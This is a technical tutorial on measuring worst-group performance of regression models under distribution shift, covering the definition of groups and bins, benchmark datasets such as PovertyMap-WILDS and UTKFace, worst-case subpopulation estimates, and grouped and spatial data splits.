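# Evaluating worst-group performance of regression models under distribution shift

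## What a worst-group score is and why it is reported

A regression model predicts a number from an input, such as the temperature from a photograph of the sky or the wealth of a village from a satellite image. Evaluators usually test it on examples that were not in its training data and compute one score over all of them. If each example is also labeled by country, camera or type of district, they can compute a score for each group and report the worst one, called the worst-group score. This score matters most under distribution shift, when people use a model on data that differ from its training data, because accuracy then often drops far more for some groups than for others.

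Poverty mapping is a well-known example. In *WILDS*, a collection of ten datasets with realistic shifts, Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) trained a neural network to predict an index of household assets from satellite images of African villages, and tested it in countries that were absent from the training data. The Pearson correlation between predicted and actual wealth was 0.78 over all test villages, but 0.45 in the worse of two groups, urban and rural villages. Squaring these correlations shows that a straight line fitted to the predictions would account for about 61% of the variance in wealth overall and about 20% in the worse group. Part of the overall correlation comes from telling towns from countryside, which is easy but of little help to an agency that has to rank rural villages against one another. Later models do better. In *Latent Domain Modeling Improves Robustness to Geographic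 Shifts*, Crasto and Rolf (2025) reached 0.57 in the worse group and 0.82 overall by also giving the model each image's location, which narrowed the gap from 0.33 to 0.25.

### Groups and scores in symbols

Write $x$ for the input, $y$ for the real-valued target and $f$ for the model, so that $f(x)$ is the prediction. A group $g$ is a set of examples that share a recorded label, and $P_g$ is the distribution from which its examples come. Papers often call a group a domain when they treat it as a data source of its own; Crasto and Rolf use the two words interchangeably. Let $S_g(f)$ be the score of $f$ on the test examples of group $g$ alone. With $G$ groups, the group-averaged score is

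$$S_{\text{avg}}(f) = \frac{1}{G}\sum_{g=1}^{G} S_g(f),$$

and the worst-group score is

$$S_{\text{worst}}(f) = \min_g S_g(f) \ \text{ for a correlation}, \qquad S_{\text{worst}}(f) = \max_g S_g(f) \ \text{ for an error}.$$

The pooled score is computed over all $n$ test examples, without group labels. For the mean absolute error (MAE) or the mean squared error (MSE), it equals $\sum_g (n_g/n)\,S_g(f)$, where $n_g$ is the number of test examples in group $g$, so larger groups have more weight. Suppose 95 of 100 test villages are urban, with an MAE of 1, and the other five are rural, with an MAE of 4. The pooled MAE is then 1.15, the group-averaged MAE is 2.5 and the worst-group MAE is 4. A pooled correlation is not generally a weighted average of the group correlations, and it can be higher or lower than all of them.

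### Kinds of shift

Under covariate shift, the distribution of the inputs, $P(x)$, changes while the relation of input to target, $P(y \mid x)$, stays fixed. *C-Mixup* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2022) defines it this way for regression across domains. For example, metal roofs might be rare in the training countries and common in the test country, but indicate the same level of wealth in both. A model that learned this relation correctly can still use it in the test country, although it may have seen too few metal roofs in training to learn it well.

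Conditional shift is a change in $P(y \mid x)$. Koh and colleagues note that earlier work used metal roofs as a sign of wealthier households in Kenya and Uganda, but that in other countries the same roofs may indicate poorer ones. A model that learned the first pattern would then make errors in those countries, and more images from Kenya and Uganda would not correct them unless the images also contained some clue to the country.

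Distinguishing a shift in the inputs from a change in the relation between inputs and target requires labeled examples from the new group, since unlabeled inputs can only show that the inputs have shifted. *General and Estimable Learning Bound Unifying Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2025) studies a regression problem with 180 enzyme families as domains, where the target is the transition temperature of a mutated enzyme. A small network is trained on the largest family and tested on each of the other 179, and the method splits an upper bound on the error into a part due to the inputs and a part due to the changed relation. The estimated bounds follow the measured errors fairly closely, so the split is informative in this case.

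Two other terms, subpopulation shift and domain generalization, describe which groups appear at test time. Koh and colleagues write the training data as a mixture $\sum_g q_g^{\text{train}} P_g$ and the test data as the same mixture with weights $q_g^{\text{test}}$. In subpopulation shift, all test groups also occur in training and only the weights differ, as when a model trained mostly on urban villages is used for a mostly rural survey. In domain generalization, the test groups have zero weight in training, as when a model trained on data from Angola makes predictions for Kenya.

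Subpopulation shift can produce a conditional shift for any model that does not receive the group label, even when nothing changes within each group. Suppose metal roofs are equally common in countries A and B, but villages with metal roofs have a wealth index of 1 in A and −1 in B. If nine in ten training villages come from A, the prediction for a metal roof that minimizes squared error is 0.8, but it is −0.8 for a test set in which nine in ten villages come from B.

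An evaluator can take the worst score over groups that appear in the training data, groups that don't, or some combination. Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Shortcut to Nowhere*, predict age from photographs of faces and report the largest error over five ethnic groups, all of them present in training. Yao and colleagues predict rates of violent crime and report the largest error over US states absent from the training data. The poverty case combines the two, since the training data include the urban and rural categories but not the countries being tested.

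### What the worst score answers

A pooled error estimates the average error on future examples if the groups appear in the same proportions as in the test set. A worst-group error requires no assumption about the proportions. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) explain why in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*. The largest expected loss over all possible mixtures of the groups equals the largest expected loss of any single group, because a weighted average cannot exceed its largest term. In the village example above, an MAE of 4 is therefore the upper limit for any mix of urban and rural villages, up to sampling error. This reasoning applies to losses that average over examples, such as MAE and MSE, but not to correlations.

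The worst MSE over the known groups is not an upper bound on the MSE for a new group without further assumptions. Freni, Fries and colleagues (2025) show in *Maximum Risk Minimization with Random Forests* that if the inputs have the same distribution in every group and the noise in the target is equally large everywhere, the bound also holds for any group whose true regression function is a weighted average of those of the known groups. Satellite images from different countries are unlikely to meet the first condition.

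A model can have a good average score and a very bad worst-group score, as an example from *Maximin effects in inhomogeneous large-scale data* (Meinshausen and Bühlmann, 2014) shows. Two independent inputs each have variance 1, and the target is $x_1 + \eta x_2$ plus noise, where $\eta$ differs between groups and ranges evenly from −4 to 6. A least-squares fit to the pooled data uses the mean of $\eta$, which is 1, and so predicts $x_1 + x_2$. By the paper's formula, the variance that this model explains, compared with always predicting zero, is $2\eta$. That averages 2 across groups, but in the group with $\eta = -4$ it is −8, far worse than predicting zero. A model that predicts $x_1$ alone explains a variance of 1 in every group, so its average is half as high, but its worst-group score is 1 instead of −8.

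The same reversal occurs in real data. In the SkillCraft data, the task is to predict the reaction latency of strategy-game players, and the groups are leagues. Yao and colleagues found that ordinary training, which minimizes the average loss over all training examples (empirical risk minimization, or ERM), had a root mean squared error (RMSE) of 5.89 on average and 10.18 in the worst league. V-REx, which penalizes unequal losses across domains, had an RMSE of 6.06 on average and 7.44 in the worst league. An evaluator who looked only at the average would choose ERM, whose error is about 3% lower than V-REx's on average but more than a third higher in the worst league.

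Crasto and Rolf explain that ERM is prone to this because different groups may need different features of the input. A model that minimizes the average loss can underfit the features that matter in a group with few training examples, or rely on misleading features that happen to work in a group with many, because neither mistake raises the average loss much.

Reporting the gap between the best and worst groups has the drawback that a developer can close it by making the better group worse, though some work on fairness does aim at equal errors. *Fair Regression* (2019) proposes bounded group loss, which minimizes the overall loss subject to a limit on each group's loss. *Review of Mathematical frameworks for Fairness in Machine Learning* (2020) points out that this amounts to minimizing the worst group's loss while keeping the overall loss good, and that it does not make predictions for every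 group as poor as those for the group that is hardest to predict. In the experiments in *Minimax Group Fairness* (2020), minimizing the highest group error gave an overall error no worse than equalizing the errors did, and some groups had markedly lower errors.

### Why regression is different from classification

Most conventions of worst-group evaluation come from classification, where accuracy is the obvious score and the classes help define the groups. Sagawa and colleagues used bird photographs in which waterbirds mostly appear against water and landbirds against land. The two classes and two backgrounds give four groups. The smallest, waterbirds on land, has only 56 of the 4,795 training images. Standard training reached 97.3% accuracy on average and 60.0% in the worst group. Readers can compare these percentages directly with each other and with those from another dataset.

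A continuous target has no classes to combine with an attribute such as ethnicity or country, so Xu and colleagues divide the target's range into bins and combine those with the attribute instead. They call the resulting groups auxiliary partitions. The choice of groups greatly affects the worst-group score. In their age-prediction task, ERM has an MAE of 7.4 years overall, 9.2 years in the worst of the five ethnic groups, and 73.6 years in the worst combination of ethnicity and age bin among those with no faces in the training data. That last group may contain very few test faces.

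Regression errors also vary in size. To show the effect of this, Xu and colleagues built a classification task and a regression task on images of digits, with the same link between background color and target in training. The classifier was nearly always right or nearly always wrong, depending on whether a class was common for that color. The regression model predicted a digit's angle of rotation, and its error grew smoothly as the angle moved away from the range that was common for the color. A model can learn from examples with similar targets, so a group with few training examples doesn't necessarily have a high error.

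A group's error also depends on how noisy its data are. In the setting of Freni and colleagues, the MSE of a model in group $g$ is the mean squared distance between the model and the group's true regression function, plus the variance of the noise in that group. Suppose the noise variance is 4 in one group, where the model matches the true function exactly, and 1 in another, where the mean squared distance is 2.25. The MSEs are 4 and 3.25, so the worst-group score is the MSE of the first group, where no model could do better. Regret, which is the model's error minus the error of the best available predictor in each group, removes this effect in principle, but an evaluator has to estimate the best predictor's error.

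Finally, errors in opposite directions can cancel out in an average. A model may overestimate wealth in every rural village and underestimate it in every urban one, and still have a mean signed error close to zero over all villages. The correlation within each group would also miss this problem, because adding a constant to every prediction in a group does not change the correlation.

### Origins

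The worst-group approach to heterogeneous data started in regression. Meinshausen and Bühlmann observed that a pooled fit can do very well in some periods or groups and explain almost nothing in others. They proposed maximin effects, the linear coefficients that maximize the explained variance in the group where it is lowest. Sagawa and colleagues brought a related aim to large neural networks with group distributionally robust optimization (group DRO), which minimizes the largest average loss of any training group, and tested it on classification. Koh and colleagues then standardized datasets, splits and scores for ten tasks, but only the poverty task involves predicting a single real number. In later benchmarks made for regression, Yao and colleagues reported average and worst-domain scores on four datasets, and Xu and colleagues did so for faces, sky photographs, poverty maps and the running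 time of computer programs. Xu and colleagues describe earlier work on spurious correlations as confined to classification, which is slightly overstated because Yao and colleagues had already built a regression task with a misleading link between color and angle. Still, Freni and colleagues also observe that most applications of group DRO concern classification.

Anyone evaluating a regression model's worst-group performance has to define the groups first, because they determine which failures can be detected. The split between training and test data then determines whether those groups are new to the model. If one group scores low, the evaluator needs a comparison run to find out whether the shift caused the low score or the group is simply hard to predict. The evaluator should choose the score before seeing any results, since the worst group by correlation can differ from the worst group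 by absolute error. The next steps are to estimate the worst group's score and its uncertainty, and to set the rule for choosing among models. Testing whether a different training method raises that score makes sense only after these steps.

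## Choosing the dataset and defining its groups

The choice of dataset largely determines which failures an evaluator can find. Three collections of regression data come with group labels and published splits. Koh and colleagues provide PovertyMap-WILDS, the poverty task described above. Yao and colleagues tested their training method, C-Mixup, on that task and four others. Xu and colleagues assembled four datasets for what they call deep spurious regression, in which an attribute such as ethnicity or camera correlates with the target in training but predicts it unreliably at test time. The table lists all nine datasets, with sizes given as training / validation / test.

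| Dataset and source | Target | Groups | Size and split | Score | Groups compared for the worst score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PovertyMap-WILDS (Koh and colleagues) | Wealth index of a village | 23 African countries, each urban and rural (46 domains) | 19,669 villages; five folds, each with its own held-out countries | Pearson r | Urban and rural villages |
| RCF-MNIST (Yao and colleagues) | Rotation angle, scaled to 0–1 | Images whose color follows or reverses a rule | Size not given; 80% follow the rule in training, 20% in the test | RMSE | None |
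| Communities and Crime (Yao and colleagues) | Violent crime rate, scaled to 0–1 | 46 US states | 1,390 / 231 / 373, from 31 / 6 / 9 states | RMSE | 9 test states |
| SkillCraft (Yao and colleagues) | Reaction latency of a player | 8 leagues | 1,878 / 806 / 711, from 4 / 1 / 3 leagues | RMSE | 3 test leagues |
| Drug-target interactions (Yao and colleagues) | Binding activity | Years | Size not given; 2013–2018 for training and validation, 2019–2020 for the test | Pearson r | 2 test years |
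| UTKFace (Xu and colleagues) | Age, 1–116 years | 5 ethnic groups | 17,620 / 2,753 / 3,730 | MAE | Ethnic groups; ethnicity by age bin |
| SkyFinder (Xu and colleagues) | Temperature, −27.2 to 50 °C | 47 webcams | 64,945 / 9,335 / 6,766 | MAE | Webcams; webcam by temperature bin |
| PovertyMap, smaller version (Xu and colleagues) | Wealth index, −1.1 to 2.5 | 20 countries | 6,034 / 475 / 545 | MAE | Countries; country by wealth bin |
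| CodeNet (Xu and colleagues) | Run time of a program, 0–1,000 ms | 13 programming languages | 19,500 / 6,374 / 6,374 | MAE | Languages; language by run-time bin |

### What the datasets contain

PovertyMap-WILDS is a dataset of satellite images with 46 domains, but its official worst-group score compares only two groups, all urban and all rural villages in the test countries. A model could therefore rank villages badly in one test country and still score well if its predictions for the others are good. An evaluator who cares about individual countries has to compute the correlation within each one.

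Communities and Crime has 122 features per community, such as median family income and the share of police officers assigned to drug units. The nine test states average about 41 communities each, so chance can strongly affect which state scores worst. SkillCraft describes players of a real-time strategy game by 17 measurements of how they play. Its leagues are ordered by skill, and a test league between two training leagues is probably easier than one above or below them all. Yao and colleagues give only the number of leagues in each part of the data, so readers can't tell which case applies. In the drug-target data, the model predicts how strongly a small molecule binds to a protein, and the worst score is the lower of the correlations for 2019 and 2020. Both years come after the training period, so the test resembles a laboratory using the model on newly published compounds.

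Yao and colleagues made the synthetic dataset RCF-MNIST by rotating images of clothing and coloring them according to the angle. If $g$ is the angle scaled to lie between 0 and 1, 80% of the training images have a red value of $g$ and a blue value of $1-g$, and the other 20% have these values swapped. In the test set, 80% have the swapped colors. With ordinary training, the RMSE was 0.162 on this test set and 0.111 without the shift.

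Yao and colleagues report no worst-group score for RCF-MNIST. Grouping its images only by whether they follow or reverse the color rule would be too coarse, because the reversed group would contain both images on which the color shortcut does no harm and images on which it fails completely. The target value $g$ distinguishes them. A model that used only the color and applied the usual rule would predict $1-g$ for a reversed image, an error of $|1-2g|$. The error is zero at $g = 0.5$, where both rules give the same purple, and 1 at either end of the range.

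Some groups in Xu and colleagues' datasets are far larger than others. The UTKFace training set has 8,392 faces from the largest ethnic group and 830 from the smallest. (The paper's appendix gives 10,222 and 1,711, but the percentages beside these figures fit the whole dataset of 24,103 faces, not the training set.) SkyFinder has 3,464 training images from one webcam and 14 from another. CodeNet has exactly 1,500 training programs in each language, so any scarcity is in the run times, which cluster around typical values in the training set but are spread evenly from 0 to 1,000 ms in the test set. Xu and colleagues chose run time as the target because the pretrained language model in their experiments had already learned from the dataset's memory-use figures.

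They also made the test sets more balanced than the training sets, across attributes, target values or both. Even the pooled MAE therefore gives rare cases more weight than they would have in a random sample of users or villages, so it shouldn't be read as the error to expect in ordinary use.

### Attributes, held-out domains and bins of the target

The simplest groups are defined by an attribute that occurs in both training and test data, such as ethnicity in UTKFace, or by held-out domains, such as the test states in Communities and Crime. High error in a held-out state may mean that crime there follows a different pattern, while high error for an ethnic group may only mean that the training set has too few faces from that group.

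Neither grouping would reveal a model that is accurate for every ethnic group on average but fails on elderly people from one of them. The combinations of attribute and target bin that Xu and colleagues use can reveal it. With $K$ non-overlapping bins $B_1, \dots, B_K$, a group is a pair of bin and attribute value,

$$g = (k, a), \qquad n_g = |\{i : y_i \in B_k,\ a_i = a\}|,$$

where $n_g$ is the number of training examples in the group. They then sort the groups into four classes by this number:

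- many-shot groups, with more than 100 training examples
- medium-shot groups, with 20 to 100
- few-shot groups, with fewer than 20
- zero-shot groups, with none (CodeNet has no such class)

The average error and the worst-group error are reported for each class. UTKFace therefore has five worst-group errors, one across the ethnic groups and one within each class, so anyone making a claim about its worst group has to specify which one they mean.

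Target bins have two drawbacks that attributes do not. A user cannot tell in advance whether a case belongs to a bad group, because the true target is unknown when the prediction is made. Also, if the target is noisy, even the best possible model will have large errors in the extreme bins. Suppose the target is the sum of a signal that the model can recover exactly and independent noise that it cannot predict, both normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1. The best prediction is the signal. Among examples whose target is 2, the signal is only 1 on average, because high targets tend to have positive noise. The best model therefore underestimates these examples by 1 on average, even without any shift or shortcut.

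### How the error changes with distance from the training data

Errors behave differently in regression and classification, although crossing an attribute with target bins makes regression look like classification with many classes. The digit experiment of Xu and colleagues, described earlier, showed this difference on two closely matched tasks. A classifier named a digit from 1 to 9, and a regression model predicted the angle of a rotated 2. For each of the three background colors, the training distribution was the same in both tasks, and both test sets contained all combinations of color and target equally often.

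The classifier's abrupt failures make sense because predicting one of nine classes doesn't require a neural network to treat a 4 as close to a 3. The regression error grew gradually because a digit rotated a few degrees beyond its color's usual range looks much like the digits within that range.

The same pattern appears on real faces. Xu and colleagues removed some age intervals from the UTKFace training data and cut off the youngest and oldest ages. A model with ordinary training had an MAE of 10.1 years at ages that remained in the data, 13.5 years in the gaps between them and 25.7 years outside the remaining age range. Part of the last figure may be due to very old faces being hard to judge even with training data. Still, the zero-shot class clearly combines gaps that have training data on both sides with ranges beyond all the data. The gaps are a much less serious problem, so an evaluator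 should report the two separately.

The number of training examples in a group is a poor guide to which group will do worst. In UTKFace, ordinary training had an MAE of 18.6 years in the worst many-shot group and 13.2 in the worst few-shot group. In Xu and colleagues' version of PovertyMap, the worst few-shot group had a higher error than the worst zero-shot group, 2.45 against 2.00. A group's error may also depend on how well the training data cover neighboring groups and on how noisy or ambiguous its images are. The four classes help describe the training data, but the evaluator still has to check each group's error.

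### What bin width changes

The width of the bins affects both a group's class and its measured error. The effect on class is easy to calculate for ColoredRotatedMNIST, another synthetic dataset from Xu and colleagues. Its angles run from 0° to 180°, and each of its four background colors has a main range of 45°. For each color, the training set has 10 images per degree inside the main range and about 1.1 per degree outside it (50 images in each of the other three 45° ranges).

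| Bin width | Images per bin, main range | Class | Images per bin, elsewhere | Class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1° | 10 | Few-shot | About 1 | Few-shot or zero-shot |
| 5° | 50 | Medium-shot | About 6 | Few-shot |
| 15° | 150 | Many-shot | About 17 | Few-shot |
| 45° | 450 | Many-shot | 50 | Medium-shot |

With 1° bins, about a third of the bins outside the main range would be empty, and the dataset would have no many-shot or medium-shot groups. With 45° bins, every group would be many-shot or medium-shot. The training data are the same in both cases, so a claim that a method helps "few-shot groups" means little without the bin width.

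The measured worst error depends on bin width because a wide bin averages over easy and hard examples. Suppose the error outside a color's main range rises steadily from 5° at the near edge to 50° at the far edge, 45° away. A single bin over this range has an average error of 27.5°. Three bins of 15° have errors of 12.5°, 27.5° and 42.5°, so the worst error rises to 42.5°. With nine bins of 5°, it rises to 47.5°. Splitting bins can never lower the worst MAE or MSE, since the error of a wide bin is a weighted average of the errors of its parts. Two studies with different bins can therefore report different worst errors for identical predictions.

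Narrow bins also leave very few test examples in each group. Xu and colleagues report both the MAE and the geometric mean of the absolute errors, which are equal only if all the errors in a group are the same. For real-valued errors, that almost always means the group has only one example. The worst zero-shot group in UTKFace, with the MAE of 73.6 years noted earlier, has the same geometric mean to two decimals, so its score is almost certainly the error on a single face. In their version of PovertyMap, the two figures agree to two decimals in all four classes, so each of those worst scores probably comes from one image.

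An evaluator can avoid this by choosing a bin width that suits how the predictions will be used, such as five years if a difference of five years matters to the user, and then merging neighboring bins until each has enough test examples. Bins with equal numbers of examples need no merging, but they become very wide where data are scarce and so hide errors at the extremes. The evaluator should fix the bins before seeing any errors and publish their edges. Bin width can vary even within one dataset. Xu and colleagues used 20 ms bins to construct the CodeNet training set and 50 ms bins to even out its test set.

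### One dataset, two problems

PovertyMap appears twice in the table because the two versions test different things. Koh and colleagues test whether a model can rank villages in countries absent from its training data. Xu and colleagues treat country as a spurious attribute, because a model might learn that villages in one country are usually poor and use the country's appearance as a shortcut, which would fail for the richer villages there.

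That problem requires the test countries to occur in training. The paper doesn't list them, but it implies that they do. Xu and colleagues count 20 countries in the dataset and 20 in the training set, which leaves none for the test set alone. They also report errors for many-shot test groups, and a test village can only be in such a group if the training set has more than 100 villages from the same country and wealth bin. (Their figures for the largest country differ, with 1,159 training images in one place and 1,521 in another, so anyone who reuses the data should count again.)

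A zero-shot group in this version is a known country at a level of wealth for which it has no training examples. Under the same definition, with country as the attribute, every test village in PovertyMap-WILDS would be zero-shot. PovertyMap-WILDS also uses a different score, the correlation in the worse of two settings, while this version uses the MAE in the worst of 20 countries. Results on one version therefore do not carry over to the other. Group DRO had a lower error than ordinary training in the worst country of Xu and colleagues' version, but in Yao and colleagues' comparison it had a lower correlation than ordinary training in the worse setting of PovertyMap-WILDS.

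An agency that wants to map a country that has no household survey should use the held-out countries of PovertyMap-WILDS. The version with known countries better fits an agency whose surveys reached every country but missed, say, the richest villages in some of them.

### When group labels are missing or too coarse

Sometimes the data have no suitable group labels, or the harm is concentrated in a combination of groups that nobody labeled. In *Evaluating Model Performance Under Worst-case Subpopulations*, Li, Namkoong and Xia (2024) give the example of a model that predicts doses of warfarin, a blood thinner. Its squared error varied much more across combinations of age and race than across age groups or races alone. Instead of listing every combination, they compute the worst average loss over all subpopulations that make up at least a share $\alpha$ of the data.

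The evaluator first chooses the attributes $Z$ that may define a subpopulation, which can be continuous, like age or distance to a road. Let $\mu(Z)$ be the expected loss of the model for examples with attributes $Z$. A distribution $Q$ of these attributes counts as a subpopulation if the data are a mixture of $Q$ and some other distribution, in which $Q$ has a weight of at least $\alpha$. The worst-case loss is

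$$W_\alpha = \sup_Q \mathbb{E}_{Z \sim Q}[\mu(Z)] = \inf_\eta \left\{ \eta + \frac{1}{\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\max(\mu(Z) - \eta,\, 0)\big] \right\}.$$

The expression on the right avoids a search over all subpopulations. The minimum is at the value of $\eta$ that a share $\alpha$ of the expected losses exceeds, and $W_\alpha$ is the average of the expected losses above that value. In finance, this quantity is called conditional value-at-risk.

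Any group that makes up at least a share $\alpha$ of the data and whose membership depends only on $Z$ has an average loss of at most $W_\alpha$. In the earlier example, 95 urban villages have an MAE of 1 and five rural ones have an MAE of 4. If $Z$ is the setting (urban or rural), $W_{0.05}$ is 4. $W_{0.1}$ is 2.5, because the worst tenth of the data contains five rural and five urban villages. Like the earlier argument about mixtures of groups, the method does not apply to correlations.

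A small example shows the effect of choosing $Z$. Suppose ten villages fall into five equally common levels of population density, and the mean loss at each level equals the true expected loss at that level.

| Density level | Losses of the two villages | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| A | 8 and 5 | 6.5 |
| B | 11 and 1 | 6 |
| C | 4 and 2 | 3 |
| D | 3 and 3 | 3 |
| E | 2 and 1 | 1.5 |

The average loss is 4. If $\alpha$ is 0.3, the subpopulation must contain the equivalent of three villages. The worst one consists of both villages at level A and half the weight of each village at level B, so $W_{0.3} = (2 \times 6.5 + 1 \times 6)/3 \approx 6.33$. Averaging the three highest losses, 11, 8 and 5, would give 8, but that would be correct only if $Z$ identified individual villages. Density does not distinguish the village with a loss of 11 from its neighbor with a loss of 1, and part of that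 11 may be due to chance. Li and colleagues point out that the expected loss equals the observed loss only when $Z$ includes both the input and the target.

In practice the expected losses are unknown, and the evaluator has to estimate them. Li and colleagues do this with labeled data that played no part in training the model:

1. Choose $Z$ and $\alpha$, compute the model's loss on each example, and divide the data into several parts.
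2. Set one part aside. On the others, train a second model, such as boosted decision trees, to predict the loss from $Z$.
3. Still on the other parts, find the threshold that a share $\alpha$ of the predicted losses exceeds.
4. On the part set aside, average the highest share $\alpha$ of predicted losses.
5. Correct this average for errors in the second model. For each example in the part set aside whose predicted loss is above the threshold, take the observed loss minus the predicted loss. Add up these differences, divide by $\alpha$ times the number of examples in that part, and add the result to the average.
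6. Repeat with each part set aside in turn, and average the results. The variation within the parts also gives a confidence interval.

If exactly a fraction $\alpha$ of the examples lie above the threshold, and the threshold is the same in both sets of data, the predicted losses cancel. The estimate is then the average observed loss of the examples that the second model marked as difficult. Li and colleagues prove that, because of the correction, the final estimate can converge at the usual rate for a sample mean even if the second model learns more slowly. But their error bounds grow in proportion to $1/\alpha$, so small subpopulations need much more data.

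The evaluator can set $\alpha$ to the share of a group they want to protect. For warfarin, Li and colleagues used 5%, the share of all patients who were aged 50 or over and belonged to the smallest racial group in that age range. Or the evaluator can set the highest acceptable loss and find the smallest $\alpha$ at which $W_\alpha$ stays within it. In the village example, $W_\alpha$ equals $6 + 0.1/\alpha$ for $\alpha$ between 0.2 and 0.4, so with a limit of 6.3, the smallest acceptable share is one third. Every subpopulation defined by density that contains at least a third of the villages then meets the limit, but smaller ones may not.

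Li and colleagues compared four models on 4,788 warfarin patients, using all the input features as $Z$ and the squared error in predicting the square root of the dose as the loss. Linear regression did about as well as random forests and boosted trees, even for the worst 5%, which is a good reason to prefer the simpler model. But for all four models, the loss in small subpopulations was up to six times the average. Some of this difference may come from patients whose dose is hard to predict from the recorded features, and the method cannot distinguish that from a fault in the model.

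A classification experiment on satellite images shows that worst-case loss can also help in choosing a model for later data. Four models had similar accuracy, 59% to 61%, on images from the training period, but different models had the lowest average loss and the lowest worst-case loss. On images from 2016–2018, the model with the lowest worst-case loss did better than the one with the lowest average loss. Its loss was 2.84 versus 2.94 overall, and 3.08 versus 4.46 in Africa, the region where all four models were least accurate. The experiment covered only one dataset and four models, but choosing by worst-case loss required no images from the later period.

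The result still depends on $Z$. When Li and colleagues added the true class of each image to $Z$, the worst-case losses rose considerably, because subpopulations could then consist mainly of the hardest classes. In regression, adding the target would have the same drawback as target bins, since it selects examples with unlucky noise. If $Z$ is too narrow, a group that the model predicts poorly can remain hidden inside a larger one. Every subpopulation is part of the data already collected, so a low $W_\alpha$ does not guarantee good performance in a country missing from those data. Testing performance on new countries requires a split that holds out whole countries.

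## Splitting the data: random, grouped, spatial and time-ordered

After defining the groups, the evaluator decides which of them to include in training. A random split estimates the error on new examples from groups included in training. A grouped split estimates the error on groups left out of training, and a time-ordered split estimates the error on later data. Spatial data often have no natural groups, so evaluators hold out blocks of the map or keep a minimum distance between training and test locations.

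| Split | How to make it | What the score estimates | Example of use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Draw the test examples at random | Error on new examples from known groups | Another village in a surveyed country |
| Grouped | Put whole groups in the test set | Error on new groups | A village in a country without a survey |
| Spatial | Hold out blocks of the map, or remove training points near each test point | Error at some distance from the training locations | A forest 100 km from the nearest measured plot |
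| Time-ordered | Train on data before a date and test on data after it | Error on later data | Next year's house sales |

The worst-group score also changes its meaning with the split. Let $f$ be a model whose training data include other examples from every group, and $f^{(-g)}$ a model trained without any examples from group $g$. For an error, the two worst-group scores are

$$\max_g S_g(f) \ \text{ with a random split}, \qquad \max_g S_g\big(f^{(-g)}\big) \ \text{ with a grouped split}.$$

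A random split measures worst-group error on groups that also appear in the training data, whereas a grouped split measures it on groups held out of training. The worst group may differ between the two.

### An example in which only the group matters

Suppose the target is a group effect plus noise, $y = u_g + \varepsilon$, where $u_g$ has variance 0.8 across groups and $\varepsilon$ has variance 0.2. The inputs identify only the group an example belongs to. $R^2$ is defined as $1 - \text{MSE}/\operatorname{Var}(y)$, and $\operatorname{Var}(y) = 1$ here.

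With a random split, the model can learn the mean of each group. If it has $m$ training examples per group, its MSE is $0.2 + 0.2/m$, so

$$R^2 = 0.8 - \frac{0.2}{m}.$$

That is 0.78 with 10 examples per group and 0.798 with 100. With a grouped split, the model has no information about a new group's effect, so it can do no better than predict the overall mean, which gives an MSE of $0.8 + 0.2 = 1$ and an $R^2$ of 0. In practice, $R^2$ falls slightly below zero because the model must estimate that mean from a limited number of groups. With 20 training groups, it is about −0.04.

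A flexible model can do much worse. If it treats each new group as the known group with the most similar inputs, and this similarity is unrelated to the target, the MSE is $0.8 + 0.8 + 0.2 = 1.8$ and $R^2$ is −0.8.

Switching from a random split to a grouped one raises the worst-group error more than the average error. With a random split and many examples, the MSE is about 0.2 in every group. With a grouped split and a model that predicts the overall mean, the MSE in group $g$ is $u_g^2 + 0.2$, where $u_g$ is the group effect. This averages about 1.0 across groups, five times the random-split error. If the group effects are normally distributed, the worst of 20 new groups typically has an MSE of about 3.8, which is 19 times the random-split error.

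The $R^2$ of 0.8 is still a fair estimate of the model's performance on the groups in its training data, but it doesn't show that the model would work on other groups. Real inputs seldom include a group label, but a model can identify the camera from a photograph's background, or the region from climate and soil.

### Grouped k-fold and leave-one-group-out splitting

In grouped k-fold cross-validation, every group serves once as test data:

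1. Decide which units will be new when people use the model, such as countries or patients, and label each example with its unit. Merge any units that share duplicate examples.
2. Assign whole groups to $k$ folds. Start with the largest group and put each one in the fold that has the fewest examples so far, which keeps the folds similar in size.
3. Hold out one fold for testing. Set aside some of the other groups for validation, again whole, and train on the rest.
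4. Fit all preprocessing on the training groups, then apply it unchanged to the validation and test groups.
5. Choose the model and its settings on the validation groups, and predict the test fold once.
6. Repeat for each fold, and compute the score of each group from the model that never saw it.

Leave-one-group-out splitting is the same procedure with one group per fold. Evaluators often use five or ten folds for random splits, but Roberts, Bahn and colleagues recommend making each block its own fold, because this leaves the most data for training (*Cross-validation strategies for data with temporal, spatial, hierarchical, or phylogenetic structure*, 2017). This takes more computing time. With 46 US states, every candidate model must be trained 46 times.

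Step 4 covers scaling the inputs, filling in missing values and selecting features. The most harmful mistake is replacing a category, such as a country's name, with its mean target value before splitting the data. In the example above, this would raise the $R^2$ of the grouped split from 0 to about 0.8, because the inputs would include each test group's mean target value.

Pooling the predictions from all folds and computing one correlation can also mislead. Suppose a worthless model always predicts the mean of its training data. Leaving out a group with high values lowers that mean slightly, and leaving out a group with low values raises it slightly, so the predictions fall as the targets rise. In the example with equal group sizes, the pooled correlation is about −0.89. An evaluator who reported only its square would get 0.8, the same as with the random split. Computing the MSE, or the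 correlation within each group, avoids this.

For a fair comparison between a random split and a grouped one, the evaluator should train on the same number of examples in both. Suppose ten countries have 100 villages each. Holding out one country leaves 900 villages for training and validation, while a random five-fold split leaves 800. Removing 100 villages from the larger set makes the two equal in size.

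Even a correct split grouped by country can leak information across a border. Two villages a few kilometers apart may lie in different countries but share the same soil, roads and market. If the model will be used far from any surveyed village, the evaluator should also remove training villages close to the test country.

### Nearby locations as hidden groups

Forest maps show how large this effect can be. In *Spatial validation reveals poor predictive performance of large-scale ecological mapping models*, Ploton, Mortier and colleagues (2020) used inventories of 11.8 million trees in five central African countries to predict the biomass of forest squares 1 km wide. They trained a random forest on 28,225 squares, with 36 input variables from satellite images, climate, terrain and soil data. Biomass in this region is correlated over distances of up to about 120 km, so for the spatial split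 they grouped the squares into 44 clusters, each at most 150 km across.

| Test | R² (squared correlation) | RMSE, tonnes per hectare |
|---|---|---|
| 10 random folds | 0.53 | 56.5 |
| 44 spatial folds | 0.14 | 77.5 |
| Always predicting the training mean | – | 82 |

The drop cannot be due to a smaller training set, because the spatial folds left more of the squares for training (about 98% on average) than the random folds did (90%). The RMSE confirms the low $R^2$, since the squared error under the spatial split was only about 11% lower than it would be from always predicting the mean.

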